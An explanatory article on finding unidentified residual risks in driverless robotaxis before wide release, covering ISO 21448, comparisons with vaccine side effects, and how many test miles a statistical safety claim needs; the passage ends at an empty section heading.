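# Finding a self-driving car's unknown risks before large-scale release

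## What a machine driver is and what counts as an unknown residual risk

In a self-driving car, a machine driver made up of sensors and software does all the driving, and no person has to watch the road. Engineers call the machine driver an automated driving system (ADS). Most people encounter self-driving cars as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

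Before release, a developer has to find the situations in which the car would drive dangerously. Engineers list many of these and work through the list. The situations that nobody on the project has thought of are harder to deal with, because the car will encounter them even though nobody could write tests for them.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied every safety measure. Some of it comes from hazards that the developer knows about and has accepted. The rest comes from unknown hazardous scenarios, which are traffic situations that the developer has not identified and in which the machine driver would behave dangerously.

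### What the machine driver does

The software drives by repeating four steps many times a second. First, it perceives its surroundings by turning raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Second, it predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Third, it plans a path and a speed that avoid those places. Fourth, it acts by controlling the steering, brakes, motor, indicators and headlights.

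An error in one step of this chain carries into the later steps. If a child stands half hidden behind a parked van and the perception software reports only the van, the planning software may choose a path that would be safe if only the van were there. The car then hits the child even though every later step worked correctly with the information it received.

The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), lists six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does everything. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Even at Level 2, where the system steers, brakes and accelerates, a human driver must watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the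 system handles emergencies itself, if necessary by bringing the car into a safer state, such as a stop at the roadside. Level 5 is the same, but with no limit on where or when the car can drive. Robotaxis without a person at the wheel fit Level 4.

The loss of the human backup is the change that matters for safety. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. This car does harm only if something makes the system steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive at that moment, and something else stops the camera from noticing. A driverless car has neither the human driver nor the camera that monitors them, so only the machine driver can correct an error that a person would have corrected with a tug at the wheel.

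Level 4 differs from Level 5 in its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a machine driver may drive. Standards call this the operational design domain (ODD). An operator can also use the ODD as a safety measure by keeping the car away from places it handles badly. The ODD changes often. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and the company had responded by removing freeways from its robotaxi domain in every market (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

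An operating domain can only include or exclude categories that somebody has thought to define. "Freeways" is an easy category to switch on or off, but "freeways where a road crew closed a lane an hour ago" becomes a category only after somebody has seen that it matters.

### Three sources of danger

The most familiar source of danger is a fault, such as a failed camera or chip, or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its specification. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with these faults under the name of functional safety.

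A car can also be dangerous when every part works as built, if those parts aren't good enough. For example, the sensor's range may be too short for the car's speed, or the computer may be too slow. ISO calls this a performance insufficiency.

The specification can also be incomplete, meaning the engineers never defined what the system should do in some situation. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. Even if the camera captures the sign perfectly, the system cannot process it.

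ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but performs too weakly or was incompletely specified. The border with ISO 26262 is not clean, and ISO concedes that such shortcomings could be read as another kind of systematic fault. They have a separate standard because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and then looks for departures from it. A car that does exactly what its designers wrote down will pass such a check, however much they left out. They will leave something out, because a complete specification is infeasible for a system this complex, according to Gansch and Adee (2023) of the car-parts maker Bosch's research arm, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*.

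A shortcoming, or insufficiency, can exist in a car for years without hurting anybody. It leads to dangerous behaviour when the car meets a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that exposes the shortcoming even though nothing has broken. In ISO's example, a car is on a highway when its automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. This mistaken braking requires both the insufficiency, which is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition, which is whatever about that sign, in that place, produced the mistake.

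A real failure can require several conditions in a row, each of them ordinary by itself. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) relays an example from a recall that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This could be a gap in the specification (no rule that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight) or a weakness of performance, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

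### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether the machine driver behaves hazardously in them. A scenario here is a short stretch of traffic, including its setting and events. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises what the standard requires for each combination.

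| Area | Scenarios | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Nothing further to reduce |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk, and modify the system until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search and test until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing to reduce; a scenario that testing turns up moves to area 1 |

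Areas 3 and 4 are defined separately, but a developer cannot tell them apart in advance, because nobody can know whether an unknown scenario is harmless until someone has found and examined it. A search for area 3 therefore has to go through area 4 as well.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and does not directly measure risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. If a thousand unknown scenarios each occur once in ten billion miles, together they occur once in ten million miles. A single scenario that occurs once in a million miles is ten times as dangerous as all of them combined, if the harm is the same.

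A risk can be unknown in two ways. The developer may never have imagined the scene, or may know the scene but not know that the machine driver fails in it. The second kind is easy to overlook because the scene is so ordinary. Both kinds differ from a known side effect, which is a harm or drawback of any size that somebody has identified before release.

The developer can evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios one scenario at a time. For unknown ones, Clause 11 of the standard requires the developer to show, with sufficient confidence, that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. Because nobody has identified these scenarios, the evidence has to be about their combined risk. A large and representative sample of driving can put a limit on how often they cause trouble, so the standard relies on statistics-based testing here. One method it offers is to vary the parameters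 of traffic situations, systematically or at random, and observe the results.

The acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk allowed for release. A developer might base it on traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. The validation target is how much testing, with how many failures allowed, would show that the car meets the criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour.

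The criterion and the target are easy to confuse. The criterion concerns the true rate of harm on the road, which nobody can observe directly, while the target concerns an observable test result. Suppose the criterion allows one accident per million kilometres, and the developer sets the target at one million kilometres without an accident. If accidents happen at random, a machine driver twice as dangerous as the criterion allows would still pass about one time in seven. To be convincing, the target would have to be well over one million kilometres.

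The ISO standard sets no figure for acceptable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable by society's moral standards, so a company or regulator has to choose one. Clause 13 also requires the developer to set up, before release, a process for monitoring the cars in use, because hazards that everyone missed may make it necessary to reassess the risk.

### Chance, lack of knowledge and plain ignorance

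Testing helps against some kinds of uncertainty much more than others. Gansch and Adee distinguish three kinds by how the developer's model of the world falls short, and explain them with a toy universe of two planets.

An astronomer watches two planets for a long time and works out how often each one appears in each patch of sky. The resulting model gives only the probability that a planet is in a given patch at a given moment. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance, and for a given model, more observation cannot remove it. The probabilities are also slightly off, because the astronomer has watched for a limited time. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about something the model already contains, and it shrinks with every observation. Then the planets begin to move in a way the model cannot explain, because there is a third planet. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty,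 which means not knowing that something exists at all. The astronomer has to rebuild the model, because better estimates for the first two planets would not account for the third.

Gansch and Adee give the example of a car's camera system whose designers expect only cars and pedestrians. They suppose that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The system reports nothing 4.5% of the time when the object is a car or a pedestrian, and 70% of the time when it is something else. Missed cars and pedestrians therefore make up about 4% of all encounters, and missed unknown objects make up 7%, so most of the misses come from the objects the designers did not expect. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities for unknown objects do not add up to one, so they should not be relied on. But they show how a rare class of object can cause most of the failures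 of a system that performs well on the objects it was designed for.

The designers can measure the 4.5% more accurately by showing the camera more cars and pedestrians. The 10% is harder to estimate, because their model contains no information about how much of the world it leaves out.

The remedies therefore differ. More observation and finer tuning reduce epistemic uncertainty. For ontological uncertainty, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the environment more thoroughly before release and continuing to observe it in the field afterward. Narrowing the operating domain also helps, because it leaves less room for surprises. They expect little help from backup systems inside the car, because engineers can only design for what they know. In their view, ontological uncertainty can never be fully eliminated on open roads, and the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system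 is safe enough for a stated use) should address it explicitly.

They admit that the border between epistemic and ontological is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough guide. The hand-signal crash seems to fall on that border. The car stopped when the officer waved, so its software must have had some way of handling officers and their signals, but its designers may never have considered an officer who disappears behind a passing car.

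### How large the fleets are

By November 2026, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, by Potter's count. The recall over hand signals covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to AutoSpies. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) gives a company figure of more than 400,000 trips a week in February, across the six metropolitan areas Waymo served then. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from the state regulator's published data that California alone had about 357,000 trips a week in September, so the total has very likely grown since February.

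Other fleets are harder to compare. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), but it is only testing in some of those cities. *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the Texas state register on 11 November, five more than Waymo, but warns that a registered car may not be in service.

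Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes the plan to unnamed sources of the news site Semafor, so it deserves some caution. From the roughly 4,000 cars that Stumpf gives for October, the fleet would have to double about every six months. If a fleet of 4,000 cars meets a situation once a year, a fleet of 20,000 driven in the same way would meet it about every ten weeks.

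## Why an unidentified risk differs from a known side effect

The known side effects of self-driving cars are the harms and drawbacks that people expect before release. Some affect other road users. A robotaxi may brake more sharply than the driver behind expects, or hold up traffic by stopping in its lane because the software cannot identify what is ahead. Others affect society more widely. People who drive for a living lose work, and empty cars on their way to the next passenger add to traffic. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out a less obvious harm in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Robotaxis exactly as safe as human drivers could still add deaths if their passengers came from buses and trains, because travelling by car is far more dangerous than travelling by mass transit.

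A known side effect, such as lost jobs, differs from an unidentified hazard in what people can do about the harm before it happens. The difference does not depend on severity, since lost jobs could turn out to be the largest harm of all and an unidentified hazard could turn out to be trivial.

### What people can do about a harm they know

People could count cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, once they had a name for it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two models, which had driver assistance and a person at the wheel. The article also reports that the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars is roughly twice that for human-driven ones.

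Once engineers have counted how often a car brakes needlessly, they can weigh the harm against the benefit of a car that brakes readily for pedestrians. The company can warn passengers and regulators, and an insurer can set a premium from the number and cost of past claims. If the braking happens mostly in one kind of place, such as under bridges, the operator can exclude those places from the operating domain. The operator can also set an alert for whenever a car brakes harder than some threshold on an empty road.

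People could do much of this without understanding the cause of phantom braking, which the article still describes as a mystery after years of complaints. The article also describes it as a failure nobody had anticipated. Phantom braking therefore went from an unidentified risk to a known one, even though its cause was still unexplained.

Most of these options are unavailable for a hazard that nobody has identified. Nobody can count it or weigh it against a benefit. A company can disclose that it has probably missed something, but that gives nobody anything to act on. Insurance is a partial exception. A liability policy can pay for accidents that no one foresaw, although the premium for that part of the cover is close to a guess. Some broad measures also still work. A lower speed limit makes almost any collision less severe, whatever caused it, and an operator can investigate every hard stop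 without knowing what it will find.

People can know about a harm and still handle it badly. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalyses the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Because false alarms could make the car brake violently, Uber had programmed the software to delay any emergency manoeuvre for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay used up one of those seconds. Police investigators calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

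The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and with each change it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had also given it no way to assume that a pedestrian outside a crossing was trying to cross. Uber's test drivers met such pedestrians regularly, and their training covered them. People in the company therefore knew about a hazard that the design did not account for, so whether a hazard counts as "unidentified" can depend on whether the test drivers' knowledge is considered or only the software designers'.

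### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. A trial of a few thousand patients will reveal common side effects, such as headaches and nausea, but it can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand, because the trial may not include any such patient. This is why doctors and health agencies keep monitoring a drug after it is approved.

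In August 1998, the United States approved RotaShield, its first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 7,000 infants had received it in studies before approval. The worry was intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that, across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had the condition, against one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate among the vaccinated was about double, but with only six cases, chance alone would put at least five in the vaccinated group nearly four times in ten, even if the vaccines had no effect.

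*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, recounts that less than a year after the vaccine's launch, doctors and parents had sent 15 reports of intussusception to the national reporting system, and the authorities suspended vaccination. Two investigations then put the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. At that rate, the earlier studies, with 7,000 infants, would have had about one extra case.

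The doctors running the RotaShield trials had noticed the handful of cases, and the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect. RotaShield is therefore not quite a case of an unidentified harm, because the doctors suspected the harm but had no way to measure it.

The influenza vaccine Pandemrix is a closer example of an unidentified risk. Finland began giving it in October 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, and a few months later doctors were seeing an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness. Nobody had reported narcolepsy in connection with a vaccine before that pandemic, according to Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*. The European Medicines Agency had not asked countries to watch for it.

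Once the harm was suspected, researchers could measure it. Finland keeps national records of vaccinations and diagnoses, so Nohynek and colleagues could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children across the whole country, about 916,000 people born between 1991 and 2005. They ended the main count the day before the first press reports so that worried parents would not inflate it. For every 100,000 children followed for a year, they found 9.0 new cases of narcolepsy among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, or one extra case for every 16,000 children vaccinated. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports a lower figure, 1.9 cases per 100,000 doses, or about one in 53,000. By then over 30 million people had received the vaccine.

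Once a side effect is known, researchers can design a trial to detect it. Merck was already developing the next rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield failed, and it designed a trial to check for intussusception. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck researchers, describes the design. About 70,000 infants in 11 countries received either the vaccine or a placebo, and staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose to ask about symptoms. An independent board could recommend stopping the trial if cases among the vaccinated crossed a preset limit. In simulations, a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield crossed the limit 85% to 91% of the time, and a harmless one 6% of the time.

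Every part of that design depended on knowing what to look for. The condition has a clear definition, and doctors had learned from RotaShield that most cases occur within days of a dose. Researchers could not have designed such a trial for Pandemrix and narcolepsy because they had no reason to ask about sleep.

The trial found a similar risk in both groups, although Heyse and colleagues note that a single study can never prove the absence of risk. Later studies found a small risk. The CDC now tells parents that between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated US infants might develop the condition, and doctors continue to give the vaccines. The condition that led to RotaShield's withdrawal is now a known side effect, at a lower rate, that parents can weigh for themselves.

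### Where the comparison fails

A parent who agrees to a vaccination accepts a small risk to a child in exchange for a benefit to the same child. A robotaxi passenger has at least chosen the ride, but much of the danger falls on pedestrians and others outside the car, who are not told the risks and cannot decline them. Herzberg was in effect a participant in Uber's trial, though nobody had asked for her consent.

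The risk may also fall unevenly. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred in or around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This is weak evidence that robotaxis behave worse there, because the number is low and the district gets unusually many emergency calls. But residents were exposed to those incidents whether or not they had ordered a ride.

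A vaccine also stays the same from the first infant to the ten-thousandth, so every report adds to what doctors know about one product. Driving software can change from one month to the next. Miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new version only as far as the two behave alike, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. According to Macrae, engineers at Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests.

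Traffic also changes as new types of bus and scooter appear, and a fleet that moves to another city meets vehicles that are new to its software. Updates do have one great advantage over medicine, though, because a company can replace faulty software in every car, while a doctor can't remove a dose already given to a child.

### The same driver in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. When one looks at a phone, another across town is no more likely to misjudge a gap. But in a robotaxi fleet, an undiscovered software flaw is present in every car running that software.

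In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise said the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the lidar readings that showed it correctly. A person who made that mistake would be just one careless driver, but any other Cruise car running that software would presumably have made it behind the same bus.

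Unusual objects create more opportunities for hidden flaws. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that a driver should ignore, including signs printed on shirts and signs that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A flaw in handling the upside-down sign would have no visible effect in thousands of cars until one of them encountered such an officer.

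Usually the cars would meet the trigger one by one, and the failures would be spread over months. But many cars can meet it together if a storm or a faulty update reaches the whole fleet, or if an overloaded phone network leaves them stranded. An operator cannot tell from the average number of failures which pattern to expect. Suppose that each of 4,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about four fail each day, and a day with more than a dozen failures is very rare. If instead all 4,000 fail together because of a single condition that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising each day, the average is still four a day, but an operator who watched the fleet for a year would have about a 70% chance of seeing no failures.

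The harm can also grow faster than the number of cars. One stopped car blocks a lane, while fifty may cut off a neighbourhood from fire engines. Koopman and Widen therefore want the definition of risk to cover patterns of losses, including correlated ones, as well as single events. They also suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another has just become stuck, a rule that can be applied without knowing the underlying flaw.

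Because the cars in a fleet share the same driving software, engineers can correct a flaw in all of them once they understand it, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. Most of the danger comes before anyone finds the flaw.

### Does only the total matter?

A critic could reply that if a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers would have killed over the same miles, it makes little difference whether the remaining deaths came from hazards identified in advance. Searching for unknown hazards can even lead to more deaths, if it keeps worse drivers on the road for longer. On this view, a company should estimate how many deaths its cars would cause, compare that with the number human drivers would cause, and release the car if its number is lower.

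An estimate of the total harm a self-driving car will cause is a sum over known hazards, each multiplied by how often it occurs and how much harm it does, so it omits any hazard the developer hasn't identified. Suppose that human drivers would cause ten deaths over some distance, and that the hazards on the developer's list would cause four. The car is safer only if the hazards missing from the list would cause fewer than six deaths, and the list contains no information about that. Koopman and Widen warn that the missing part may be substantial if hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of extremely rare hazards make up much of the risk.

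A company doesn't need the list to measure harm, because it can count its cars' crashes, including those from causes no engineer imagined. Counting works well for frequent harms, such as minor collisions. It works badly for deaths, which are so rare that a small fleet's record gives only a poor estimate of their rate, and worse for failures that affect many cars at once. The operator in the example above, with a spotless year and an average of four failures a day, would have counted everything correctly and still been badly wrong about the risk. Before release, the company has only test driving to count from, on a much smaller scale.

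Even a correct count of total deaths can hide a problem that people should fix. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that halves road deaths while doubling the deaths of pedestrians. With invented numbers, 100 deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, might become 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would call this unfair to pedestrians. Even a critic who rejects that complaint because only the total matters should want to know why pedestrian deaths doubled. If the cause is a single flaw in the software, and removing it brings pedestrian deaths back to 20 without affecting anyone else, the total falls from 50 to 30.

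Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has historically looked for specific defects behind a pattern of losses, without weighing them against a vehicle's overall benefit. They cite its recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and saved lives on balance, they argue, people would still consider a machine designed to break the law an unreasonable risk. This disagreement with the critic is moral, so a better estimate of lives saved would not settle it.

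Much of the objection still holds. A death from an unidentified hazard is no worse than a death from a known one, and where people can estimate the total harm well, it should count heavily. It should also govern how a developer spends its time. If engineers know that their car misjudges left turns and injures people every month, they should fix the left turns before looking for a hazard that may not exist.

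## How many miles of driving a safety claim needs

A count of the harm cars do on the road includes harm from unidentified hazards as well as known ones. But serious harm is so rare per mile, even with human drivers, that a developer would have to drive enormous distances to measure it.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car causes some event, such as a death, at an average rate of *r* per mile, and that every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the miles before it. The chance of driving one mile without the event is 1 − *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without it is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which for a small *r* is almost exactly

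exp(−*rn*)

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A car that causes one event per million miles on average will get through one million miles without an event 37% of the time, two million 14% of the time and three million 5% of the time.

If a car has driven *n* miles without an event, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the event rate is below 3/*n* per mile, because any higher rate would have given the car less than a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Claiming a rate below *r* therefore requires about 3/*r* event-free miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05.

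The standard ISO 21448 contains the same calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the required distance as −ln(α)/*A*. *A* is the acceptance criterion, expressed as a rate, and α is the chance that a car whose true rate is exactly *A* passes by luck. For a criterion of one accident per million kilometres and an α of 5%, the car must drive three million kilometres without an accident.

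"95% confidence" means that a car that does not meet the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that the car meets the limit. If nearly all the cars that take the test do not meet the limit, most of those that pass may not meet it either.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, applied the formula to deaths on American roads in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, 32,719 people died in traffic in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

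The number of miles needed depends on the required confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components. The formula gives 64 million miles at 50% confidence and 422 million at 99%.

### What one death does to the test

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars kill nobody. Cars as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would pass the test, by causing none, only 5% of the time. More dangerous cars would pass even less often, but the test would also reject many cars that are safer than human drivers. Cars with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and cars with a tenth of it would still fail about one time in four.

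A developer can design a test that allows some failures but requires more driving. If the test permits one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and the cars with half the human death rate now pass 31% of the time.

The developer has to choose the rule before the driving starts. If it plans for 275 million miles without a death, has one death, and then extends the test to 435 million miles, cars exactly at the limit get a second way to pass. Their chance of passing by luck rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out any extension in the test they derive from ISO 21448. If the dangerous behaviour occurs during the test, the car fails and the developer has to start a new test, after changing the car if necessary.

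### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

Driving without a death sets an upper limit on the death rate, but to measure the rate, the developer has to count deaths. The random error in a count of *x* events is roughly the square root of *x*, so the relative error shrinks slowly as events accumulate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles of driving.

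Showing that the cars are safer than people is even harder if the difference is modest. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant. Random variation would make the gap smaller than this about half the time, so a test of this length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. The 100-car fleet would need about 225 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles and 518 years.

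| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million, in 12.5 years | 3.9 million, in 2 months | 1.6 million, in 1 month |
| Size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion, in 400 years | 125 million, in 5.7 years | 51 million, in 2.3 years |
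| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion, in about 500 years | 161 million, in 7.3 years | 65 million, in 3 years |

The required distance grows rapidly as the improvement over human drivers gets smaller. For cars only 5% better, the last figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

In Germany, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner reached a similar order of magnitude in *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They considered a car that drives itself only on motorways, where human drivers had about one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. They calculated that a car twice as safe as human drivers would need about 6.6 billion kilometres of test driving to have an even chance of proving it was safer.

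All these figures are calculated from a fixed human rate, but the real rate changes over time and isn't known exactly. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people in crashes, so the benchmark would change during a test that lasted decades. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. The rate of 1.09 includes motorcycles, which Kalra and Paddock put at about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. A robotaxi that avoids some roads and weather needs to be compared with human drivers in the same conditions, and a suitable human rate may be hard to find.

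A fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's in October 2026, would cover 275 million miles in under four months at the same non-stop pace as the imaginary fleet of 100, and 11 billion miles in 13 years. But most of Waymo's cars are already carrying passengers, so their miles come too late to inform the decision to release them. By 2020, before large-scale release, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Driving 20 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate.

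### The same problem in aviation

Engineers faced this problem before anyone planned to sell self-driving cars. Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examined it for software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls. Such software is usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

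Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. So people need close to a billion hours of evidence to support a claim about a billion hours of operation, unless they have other good reasons to trust the system.

Redundancy is one possible source of trust. If two programs do the same job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail in the same hour, provided that they fail independently. But two teams of programmers may well make mistakes on the same difficult case, and Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify independence at such low failure rates without the testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

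### Counting what the developer knew beforehand

The rule of three leaves out anything learned before the first test mile. By then, the developer will have run simulations and checked parts of the software. The developer may also have given the car a simple backup system that only has to bring it to a safe stop, and engineers can check a simple system much more thoroughly than a complicated one.

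Bayesian statistics can include such evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities with the results of the driving. But nobody can justify a complete prior. The assessor may have good reasons to be 90% confident that the rate is below a certain level, but no idea how to spread the remaining 10% over the higher rates. How it is spread hardly matters when there are many failures to count, but it can determine the answer when there have been no deaths or just one.

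Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test driving. If the stated beliefs are sound, the assessor's complete prior could not have given a lower confidence.

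In their main example, a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which means 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. From earlier evidence, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded. The assessor also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. The claim to support is only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with 95% confidence.

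The worst prior for this claim puts all the probability on two death rates. It puts 90% exactly on the company's target, the highest rate that still meets it, and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car just above the human rate fails the claim by the smallest possible margin, so its failure is the hardest to detect by driving.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 car designs are at the target, the other 100 are slightly worse than human drivers, and each design is driven 69 million miles. By the formula exp(−*rn*), about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones will have no deaths. About 95% of the designs with no deaths (893 of 940) are therefore good. On these assumptions, the assessor needs 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require.

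An assessor who begins with 10% confidence in the target needs 476 million miles of driving. This is much more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, though the comparison is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. An assessor who begins at 95% needs no driving, because they already have the required confidence.

The saving in miles is only as justified as the evidence behind the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, checks of the safety subsystems and the record of similar systems. Much of this is weak evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers check subsystems against written requirements, and a simulator contains only the kinds of road user and weather that somebody built into it, so both may miss a hazard that nobody thought of. An assessor who has seen only this evidence has reason to keep the prior well below 90%.

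The method also reacts strongly to a death. If the cars in the example kill someone after their 69 million clean miles, then under the formula of Zhao and colleagues they must drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a death before the assessor can make the same claim again. This is because the 90% covers every car that meets the target, including one that might be nearly perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so in the worst case it is very strong evidence that the car never met the target.

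To show a 20% improvement after 43 deaths, the same assessor would still need far more miles than the conventional test, 79 billion compared with 5 billion. Because the assessor's beliefs give no reason to expect the car to be better than the company's target, no amount of clean driving will justify a claim that it is.

All this assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A software update or a move to another city raises the separate problem of how many of the old miles still count.

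### When the record is incomplete

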